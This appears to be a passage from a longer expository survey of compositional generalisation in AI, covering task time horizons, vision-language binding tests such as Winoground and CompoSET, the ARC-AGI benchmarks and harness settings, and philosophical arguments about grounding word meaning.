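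Combining correct parts can also give a wrong answer. To add 1133 and 2244, we can add 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, then join the results to get 3377. The same method fails for 1160 + 2245 because 60 + 45 is 105 and the extra 1 has to carry over. Joining 33 and 105 gives 33105 instead of 3405. Training on these wrong answers eventually reduced the network's accuracy, and filtering them out restored progress. The network also learned to solve sums with a carry at the join, though the filter had removed all such examples. It had probably learned to carry from sums within each part.

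The network did not extend in the same way to a task that asked for the longest run of a repeated symbol. The strings 01111 and 11200 each contain a shorter run, but joining them creates a run of six 1s. The method for combining answers picks the longer of the two original runs, so it never produces a correct example of a run across the join. Accuracy on such cases fell almost to zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either string, but this was not visible in the network's high average score.

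Shin and colleagues also found gains on questions that join several facts and on short programs made by connecting commands. In both cases, answers built from parts were more accurate than the model's direct attempts at the whole problem. Training on examples the models made themselves was often not enough for them to master a task, but a short period of it helped reinforcement learning start on tasks where the model would otherwise rarely have found a correct answer.

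### How models complete day-long tasks

By late 2026, the strongest models were completing software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this person is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

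The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of estimating human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal proportional increases in human time also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

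A 27-hour horizon seems hard to reconcile with models that fail at a few dozen insertions and deletions. Part of the explanation is that the controlled experiments used much smaller models and usually allowed no mistakes in the final answer. Software work also offers many chances to recover. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so a wrong step often delays the result without ruining it. Success on such a task depends on the rate of mistakes that the agent never notices or cannot repair, which may be far lower than the overall rate.

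Writing out intermediate steps also makes a large difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without any written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a central estimate of 7.2 hours, but the plausible range starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit, because the model scores at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Models are evidently becoming able to complete longer chains without written steps, though these tests can no longer measure how long.

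Training also helps explain the contrast, since reinforcement learning on programming can reward a model for completing whole tasks. In experiments by He and colleagues, models learned to combine their skills through this kind of practice. Models' success at software may therefore partly reflect how much they have practiced it, and may not carry over to other kinds of long tasks.

The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time, which is far from reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents may face a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute of a task, which is the pⁿ formula with time in place of steps. On that assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under nine hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than about 25 minutes. METR fits a different curve to its data,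 so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show how a model can complete many day-long tasks and still be unsafe to rely on for tasks of a few hours.

Results from real workplaces are less impressive than the longest horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform in the company's own research. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's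 internal figure, when both require 80% success. The size of that ratio is doubtful because it depends on converting a separate index of ability into hours, but a large difference between well-specified test tasks and ordinary work would not be surprising.

Some of the remaining failures involve choices that no quick check can correct. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also chose poor measures of success. An agent that picks the wrong goal at the start can carry out every later step correctly, pass its own tests and still produce something useless. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI systems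 in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

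## Matching properties to objects in images

The captions "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" contain the same words, and both scenes contain red, blue, a cube and a sphere. They differ only in which colour belongs to which shape, so telling them apart requires binding, just as telling "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" does. Researchers compare a system that registers only which words or properties are present to a bag of words, because shuffling the words doesn't change the system's result.

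### Why word order hardly matters in training

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images with captions. It has two networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The closer the two vectors are in direction, the better the match. In contrastive training, each batch contains N images and their N captions, and training adjusts the encoders so that each image matches its own caption better than the others. For image j, training reduces the loss

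Lⱼ = −log( exp(Sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Sⱼₖ/τ) )

where Sⱼₖ is the similarity of image j to caption k, and τ sets how much small differences count. The loss approaches zero as the image's own caption outscores all the others. A second loss does the same for each caption across the images.

Suppose a batch includes a photograph of a horse eating grass, and the other captions are about a bus, a pizza and a wedding. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to pick out the right caption. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "the grass is eating the horse", which almost never happens with ordinary captions.

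Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections. Most models became only slightly worse at finding the right image. They then made the models choose between a correct caption and one with the adjectives swapped, so that a crouched cat and an open door became an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP reached 88% on these pairs but gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

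Adding swapped captions to the training batches as wrong answers raised CLIP's score on properties from 62% to 71%, and on relations from 63% to 81%. Some of this gain may not come from better binding, since a model can learn to reject an absurd sentence without using the image. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also places the problem in how CLIP compares images with text, rather than within either one.

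### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test that a model cannot pass if it ignores word order. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions, each pair using the same words in a different order, and found a photograph for each caption. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

A model scores all four combinations of image and caption. If sᵢⱼ is its score for image i with caption j, and the correct combinations are s₁₁ and s₂₂, it can pass in three ways:

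- **Text score:** each image scores higher with its own caption, so s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁.
- **Image score:** each caption scores higher with its own image, so s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂.
- **Group score:** all four of these conditions hold.

Random scores would pass the text and image tests a quarter of the time each. They would pass the group test one time in six, because both correct combinations must score higher than both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings.

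| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

None of the models Thrush and colleagues tested reached chance on the group score. A model that always gives one of the two images a higher score, whatever the caption, fails every time, so scores below chance don't mean that the models matched each caption to the wrong image.

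Winoground also tests more than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a photograph of a zebra. People's group score was only 41% on examples that depend on such non-literal reading.

### Did the metric hide what models could do?

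Later models that can write answers in text achieved considerably higher group scores. These models process the image and caption together, whereas CLIP compresses an image into a single vector before comparing it with any caption, which may lose details that the caption makes relevant. Processing them together is not enough, since VinVL also does this and scored below chance. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, cite 58.75 as the previous best result, from GPT-4V with specially designed prompts, and measured 69.75 for GPT-4.1. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, measured 62.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a much smaller model that reasons in writing, and 66.0 when it was also given the subjects, relations and objects from each caption.

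Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do. Suppose image 1 scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other, while image 2 scores 0.40 with its own and 0.35 with the other. The model has matched each image to the right caption. But caption 1 scores higher with image 2 (0.35) than with image 1 (0.30), so the model fails the group test. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the total scores for the two possible ways of pairing the images with the captions. Here the correct pairing totals 0.70 and the incorrect one 0.60. A general preference for image 2 doesn't affect this comparison, because it adds equally to both totals.

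With this metric, GPT-4.1's score rises from 69.75 to 91.38, and SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, rises from 10.25 to 67. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as the first to surpass human performance on Winoground. However, the new metric raises the chance level from one in six to one in two, and the human score of 85.5 comes from the old metric. If we rescale both scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-4.1 and people both get about 83. People would score at least as high under the new metric, since any example that passes the group test also passes the matching test. The human score also comes from crowd workers who saw only one image and one caption at a time. Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions at once.

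SigLIP's score of 67, where chance is 50, shows that its vectors contain some information about word order that the group score missed, though not much. Zhu and colleagues then trained the model on its own most confident pairings, gradually adding less confident ones. This raised its score to 72.5 without giving it any correct answers. The training also helped on tests where the two metrics are identical, so not all of the gains come from the change of metric.

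### Changing one thing in a crowded scene

The two photographs in a Winoground pair usually differ in many ways besides what the captions describe. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) avoids this by using an image generator to edit a single detail of a scene, such as the colour of a tin. On average, 8% of the pixels change, compared with about 97% in several earlier tests. The test has 80 scenes, with about 21 detected objects each, and 1,776 edits, which give many comparisons per scene.

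All 22 models with separate encoders had group scores below chance, and the best reached 13.9%. The models passed between 17% and 52% of the tests that changed one object's colour, but all except one passed less than 6% of the tests that swapped the colours of two objects. This is good evidence that detecting a colour is easier for these models than binding it to an object. Delisle and Perona also conclude that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment. But a fixed preference for one image or caption would produce the same low scores, as it does in Winoground.

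Delisle and Perona tested three models that process images and text together on 200 of the examples, asking them to choose between two options at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 42.5% of the groups right, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 13% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 12%. The order of the options strongly affected the answers. Gemini chose the correct image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second, so they averaged over both orders. The scores show that the problem remained after models scored highly on Winoground. None of the three was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores don't show how well the best current models do.

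### A wager on image generation

Image generators face the same problem in reverse, because they have to give each object the right properties. In June 2022, soon after OpenAI released DALL-E 2, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that a slightly better language model would fix most of its failures to follow complex prompts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more doubtful and pointed to prompts such as "a horse riding an astronaut". Since people usually ride horses, a generator that arranges the objects in the most familiar way will put the astronaut on top.

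Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a later $100 bet between Alexander and a commenter called Vitor, who thought the problem required a real internal model of the world. They agreed on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a llama with a bell on its tail. The horse was not among the prompts, and Marcus was not part of the bet. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a generator could produce at least one completely correct image in ten attempts for three of the five prompts. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

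| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

In 2022, Alexander counted three successes for Imagen and declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI disagreed, partly because the llama's bell was unclear and the red basketball looked orange. Judging was still somewhat subjective when *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four passes. Gwern agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won.

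The terms were so lenient that a generator with only a 10% chance of getting each image right would have had about a 65% chance of passing each prompt and about a 77% chance of winning the bet. GPT-4o got all five prompts right on its first attempt, so the lenient terms did not affect the result. But five prompts are still very few, and Surge AI had itself questioned how well the bet measured image understanding.

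In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his wager but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o also failed four times to draw a new scene with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. Marcus reports that in the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. These errors concern objects with unusual parts, which is a different difficulty from assigning familiar properties to the right object. GPT-4o correctly drew another new scene, in which a scientist in a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, so memorising the wager's prompts cannot explain all of its success.

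Alexander also found a failure, on a prompt combining a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key. Marcus offered a new bet and predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Willison (2026) shows an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut riding a pelican on a bicycle. One image shows that the model can produce this arrangement, but not how reliably it does so.

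### How models keep track of objects

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, examined how one vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, binds properties to objects. They showed it several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one. Activity in the model's middle layers mainly reflected the undescribed object's position, and activity in later layers mainly reflected its colour and shape. The model seems to identify the object's position first, then use it to retrieve the object's properties. Position thus plays a part similar to that of a role in Smolensky's tensor products. When the researchers swapped the internal signals for two positions, the model reported the other object's colour at least 93% of the time, so these signals affect its answers.

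Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) report in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* that the position signals come mostly from the part of the model that first processes the image. In the five models they studied, even patches of empty background carried information about the positions of nearby objects. Strengthening this information corrected up to 55% of the models' errors about spatial relations in ordinary photographs.

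The signals weaken when objects look alike. With 16 objects in a grid, Qwen2-VL-7B described the missing one correctly 79% of the time when the objects had varied colours and shapes, but 59% when they shared a few colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues raised accuracy to 70% by replacing the weakened position signal with the average signal from the more varied scenes.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to the model's overlapping representations of objects that share a colour or shape. When the model searches for a green T, some of its attention therefore also goes to green Ls and red Ts. These overlapping representations are much like the additive ones that help networks recombine properties.

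A simplified calculation shows why the number of similar objects matters. Suppose an object's match score with "green T" is 4 if it has both properties, 2 if it has one and 0 if it has neither, and attention is proportional to e raised to that score. The green T then has a weight of about 54.6, each green L or red T about 7.4, and each unrelated object 1. The green T receives 53% of the attention among 49 unrelated objects, but only 13% among 49 objects that each share one property with it.

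People make similar mistakes when they see a crowded display only briefly, and avoid them by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained a model to do something comparable by writing down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. After training on images with up to 10 objects, this model could count 11 to 15 objects fairly well, while the accuracy of a model trained to answer immediately fell to zero. Training the model to point to objects by their coordinates also shifted its attention towards the target object and away from similar ones.

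This method requires an extra step for every object, and the researchers trained it on coordinates that a program generated for particular tasks. They do not resolve how to teach models to use it for images in general. The models in these three studies are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may handle more similar objects before they make the same errors.

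## Working out unfamiliar rules from a few examples

The networks that learned SCAN saw thousands of commands with the correct answers, and a caption such as "a red cube on a blue sphere" states which properties go together. Recombination is harder when the solver first has to find the rule from only a few examples. François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to cope with problems like this.

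### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or by programming in the solution. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, which is one of several competing definitions. If two systems start with the same knowledge, the more intelligent one needs less experience to master an unfamiliar task. Case and Danger add in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that blind trial and error could solve any task with unlimited resources.

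This leads to the criticism that an LLM may fail at a new problem even when every step is familiar, because it has never stored the procedure that combines them. A model trained only to predict text has stored many patterns, including procedures such as long division, and can apply them to cases like those in its training data. But if it can only retrieve patterns, it cannot assemble familiar steps into a new procedure and check the result against the examples.

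Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old rules does not help. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

In a simplified, made-up puzzle of this kind, each starting grid has three shapes on a black background, and only one of the shapes remains in the resulting grid.

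| | Left | Middle | Right | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | Red square, 4 cells | Green dot, 1 cell | Blue line, 3 cells | Red square |
| Second example | Red dot, 1 cell | Blue square, 4 cells | Yellow line, 5 cells | Yellow line |
| Test | Orange line, 2 cells | Grey L, 6 cells | Blue square, 4 cells | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the red shape, the leftmost shape, the square or the largest shape. In the second, the red dot on the left and the blue square both disappear, so only "keep the largest" still fits. The answer is therefore the grey L. Anyone who solves this could already tell shapes apart, count cells and compare numbers, but had to work out which of these abilities to combine, and how.

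### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step combinations but 10 billion five-step ones, so this method works only when the rule is short.

Larger LLMs did not do much better. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that models trained only to predict text still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Progress came from two methods that adapt a system to each puzzle. One is test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's parameters on the puzzle's examples before it answers. This was the breakthrough of the 2024 competition, during which the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%,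 according to ARC Prize (2024). The other is step-by-step reasoning, first used in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. So Chollet was right that scaling up text prediction would not be enough for these puzzles, but neural networks did learn to solve many of them.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. The puzzle above, for instance, might add the rule that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest. The example outputs would then be a green square and a red line, and the answer would be an orange L. People took about five minutes on an average puzzle, up from 30 seconds.

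The winning entry in 2025 used a network with 4 billion parameters, trained on artificially generated puzzles, and solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle. Systems with larger budgets already scored much higher. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the startup Poetiq used GPT-5.2 to solve 75% of the public puzzles for under $8 each.

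The competition entries caught up within a year. In the results the foundation released on December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner, and four teams passed 85%. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning programs all run offline, so they could not use the large commercial models. Much smaller systems also made some progress. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public puzzles with a program that searches for short rules and contains no neural network.

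### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the solver receives all the evidence at the start, but in ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, an agent has to act to get it. Each of the 135 environments is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with several levels. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells it what these actions do or how to win. It has to experiment, form a theory of the game, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

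The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. To show that ordinary people could play a game, at least two of ten members of the public had to complete every level on their first try.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses roughly the middle one as the baseline, h. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

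S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. The run stops when the agent has taken five times as many actions as the baseline. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level counts for one fifteenth of the total and the last for a third. An agent that beats the baseline on one level can make up for some wasted moves on another, but it cannot score above 100% on any game.

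This makes low scores easier to interpret. A model that matched the human baseline on the first level of every five-level game, and then got no further, would score 6.7%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

The human baseline of 100% is also higher than a typical person's score, because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

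### When the model can remember its reasoning

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest score at the time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

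OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of dropping it, which is called compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. These games are easier than the hidden games used for the 7.8% score, so 38.3% is not comparable with the official scores. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting different settings for different companies' models, as long as the companies report the settings and the cost clearly.

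GPT-6 Astra then nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports the model's results on hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Reasoning preserved | Cost |
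|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, which discards earlier reasoning, Astra did much better when it reasoned longer before each move. When it kept its reasoning, reasoning longer made almost no difference. This is probably because, without its earlier reasoning, the model has to use much of its effort to work out the game again. If so, the lower scores mostly measure how well it can reconstruct a theory of the game from notes, and the higher scores are better evidence of whether it can find that theory at all. The higher scores also seem fairer to compare with human scores, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

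Memory does not explain all of the progress, because the models also became far better at these games with the standard harness over nine months. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with that harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With their reasoning preserved, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%.

### Writing down the rules of a game

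According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It expressed how a game works as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. A made-up example is "touch red → all grey tiles flip; win = no grey left". A rule like this applies to any arrangement of tiles, including those in later levels, and Astra can combine it with other rules to predict the result of a move it has never tried.

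Earlier models had more trouble with this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that had scored below 0.5%. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but fitted it into a false theory of the game.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it cannot have won by pressing keys until something worked. Two of the best entries in a 2025 preview competition largely relied on that method.

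This is some of the best evidence so far that a neural network can learn to compose rules that nobody has given it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could again call such a model partly a symbol system, but its developers did not build in the rules or the notation. The notes are not proof, however, that the rules guided the model's moves. Researchers could test that by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether the model's next moves change to match.

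Other teams have built this strategy into a harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, *Schema*, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In *Schema*, a model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against the moves so far, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness scored about 99% on the public games. This score is somewhat generous because the team used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. More importantly, people supplied the strategy. In its standard instructions at launch, the foundation told a model little more than that it was playing a game and should try to win, so Astra's habit of writing rules probably came from its training.

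### Practice on similar puzzles

A model may also do well because it has been trained on thousands of similar puzzles. Developers can have a model generate puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. With millions of these puzzles in the training data, most hidden test puzzles could resemble one the model had already solved.

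The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and in one test Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the correct colours in ARC's numbering, but the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the model was trained to solve the puzzles. Chen's 91.25% is open to the same doubt, because designers can tailor a competition entry to ARC puzzles as much as they like.

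ARC-AGI-3 offers better protection, because its hidden games use many mechanics that the public ones lack. Results on the public games are much weaker evidence. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, warns that the model in one such experiment was newer than the games, so its success shows only that it mastered the public set. A harness can also be too specialised. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game.

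Astra's scores come from hidden games, so it could not have learned their solutions from the public set. It may still have practised on similar games, though how much is unclear from ARC Prize's account. An ability gained through such practice would still be real, since Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network also became systematic through practice. But if Astra shares that network's limits, it should do much worse on games with different kinds of rules from those it trained on.

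Heavy practice also matters for Chollet's definition, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions an agent takes during the game. This leaves out computation and earlier experience, which includes a lifetime for people and an enormous training run for models. Astra needs fewer moves than people, but its best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 to $21 a game.

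### Small, predictable worlds

The games are much simpler than most situations in which people learn. Nothing changes until the agent moves, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one careful experiment can establish what a key does. If the key worked only 70% of the time, the agent would need several dozen tries to distinguish it reliably from one that worked half the time. Each game also has a definite goal, though the agent has to discover it.

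ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

Within these limits, the results bear on embodiment as well as compositionality. Astra worked out cause and effect in dozens of unfamiliar games by pressing a few keys and observing a grid of coloured cells, so learning by experiment does not require a physical body, at least in a world this simple.

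## Whether words learned from text have meaning

A model playing an ARC game can learn what "red" applies to by pressing a key and checking which cells change. But LLMs also write about horses, uranium and Paris, which many of them have learned about only from text. Critics say these words therefore mean something only to the people who read them. Their three best-known arguments rest on different premises, and only one clearly implies that a model trained only on text will perform badly.

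### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape, copies out the reply the book gives, and passes it back. A Chinese speaker outside finds the answers meaningful, though Searle understands none of them, as *I, Large Language Model* (Blog of the APA, 2025) recounts. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

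One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and would still understand nothing. His answer assumes that any understanding inside his head must be his own, which defenders of the reply deny. Our intuitions about the room may also be a poor guide to LLMs. GPT-3 has more than 100 billion parameters and needs roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce a token. At one multiplication per second, Searle would take over 3,000 years to produce one token. Few of us have reliable intuitions about a process like that, though this doesn't show that it involves understanding.

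Searle's premise is that following rules about the shapes of symbols never produces understanding, however good the results. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he also required an awareness of understanding. His Chinese room argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it makes no prediction about performance and no test score could count against it.

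### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem by asking how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings. In *Could a Language Model Know What a Dog Is?*, Travis argues that the task is difficult for people who already have a language, who might work out some of the dictionary by linking its words to things they know, but impossible for someone with no language, who would have nothing to link them to.

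Harnad's premise is that not every word can get its meaning from other words. Once some words have meaning, others can be defined in terms of them. In his example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a reader who already knows enough words does not have to look up definitions endlessly, and examines how many words are enough.

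Unlike Searle, Harnad thought machines could overcome the problem. He proposed connecting symbols to representations that come from the senses. Some would preserve the shape of what a system sees, and others would pick out the features that distinguish, say, horses from cows. He expected neural networks to learn these features.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this only connects one internal representation to another. If the symbol for "horse" gets its meaning from an internal image of a horse, we still need to know what makes that image about horses. The two species of frog described earlier illustrate this difficulty, because their brain signals are identical but mean different things.

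Harnad's argument implies that someone with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could not point out a horse, but it doesn't imply that a system trained on enough Chinese text would write Chinese badly.

### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a bolder claim in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

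Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They assume that words alone don't contain enough information to work out what speakers mean. So they expect the octopus to fail if one of the castaways asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of coconuts or the other things involved. They predict that the way LLMs use language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words are for.

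LLMs have done much better than this suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and models have improved greatly since then. The comparison is inexact, because the octopus overheard only two people, while an LLM has read a great many descriptions of coconuts, ropes and catapults. Most current models have also learned from images, human ratings or automatically checked results, so their success doesn't show what words alone can teach. But Bender and Koller meant the octopus to stand for language models, and models can evidently give useful advice about objects they have had no contact with. The prediction is also hard to refute because the word "eventually" sets no deadline.

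Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the change. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing to it. But this version of the argument no longer predicts any failure, and it is open to much the same replies as Searle's.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

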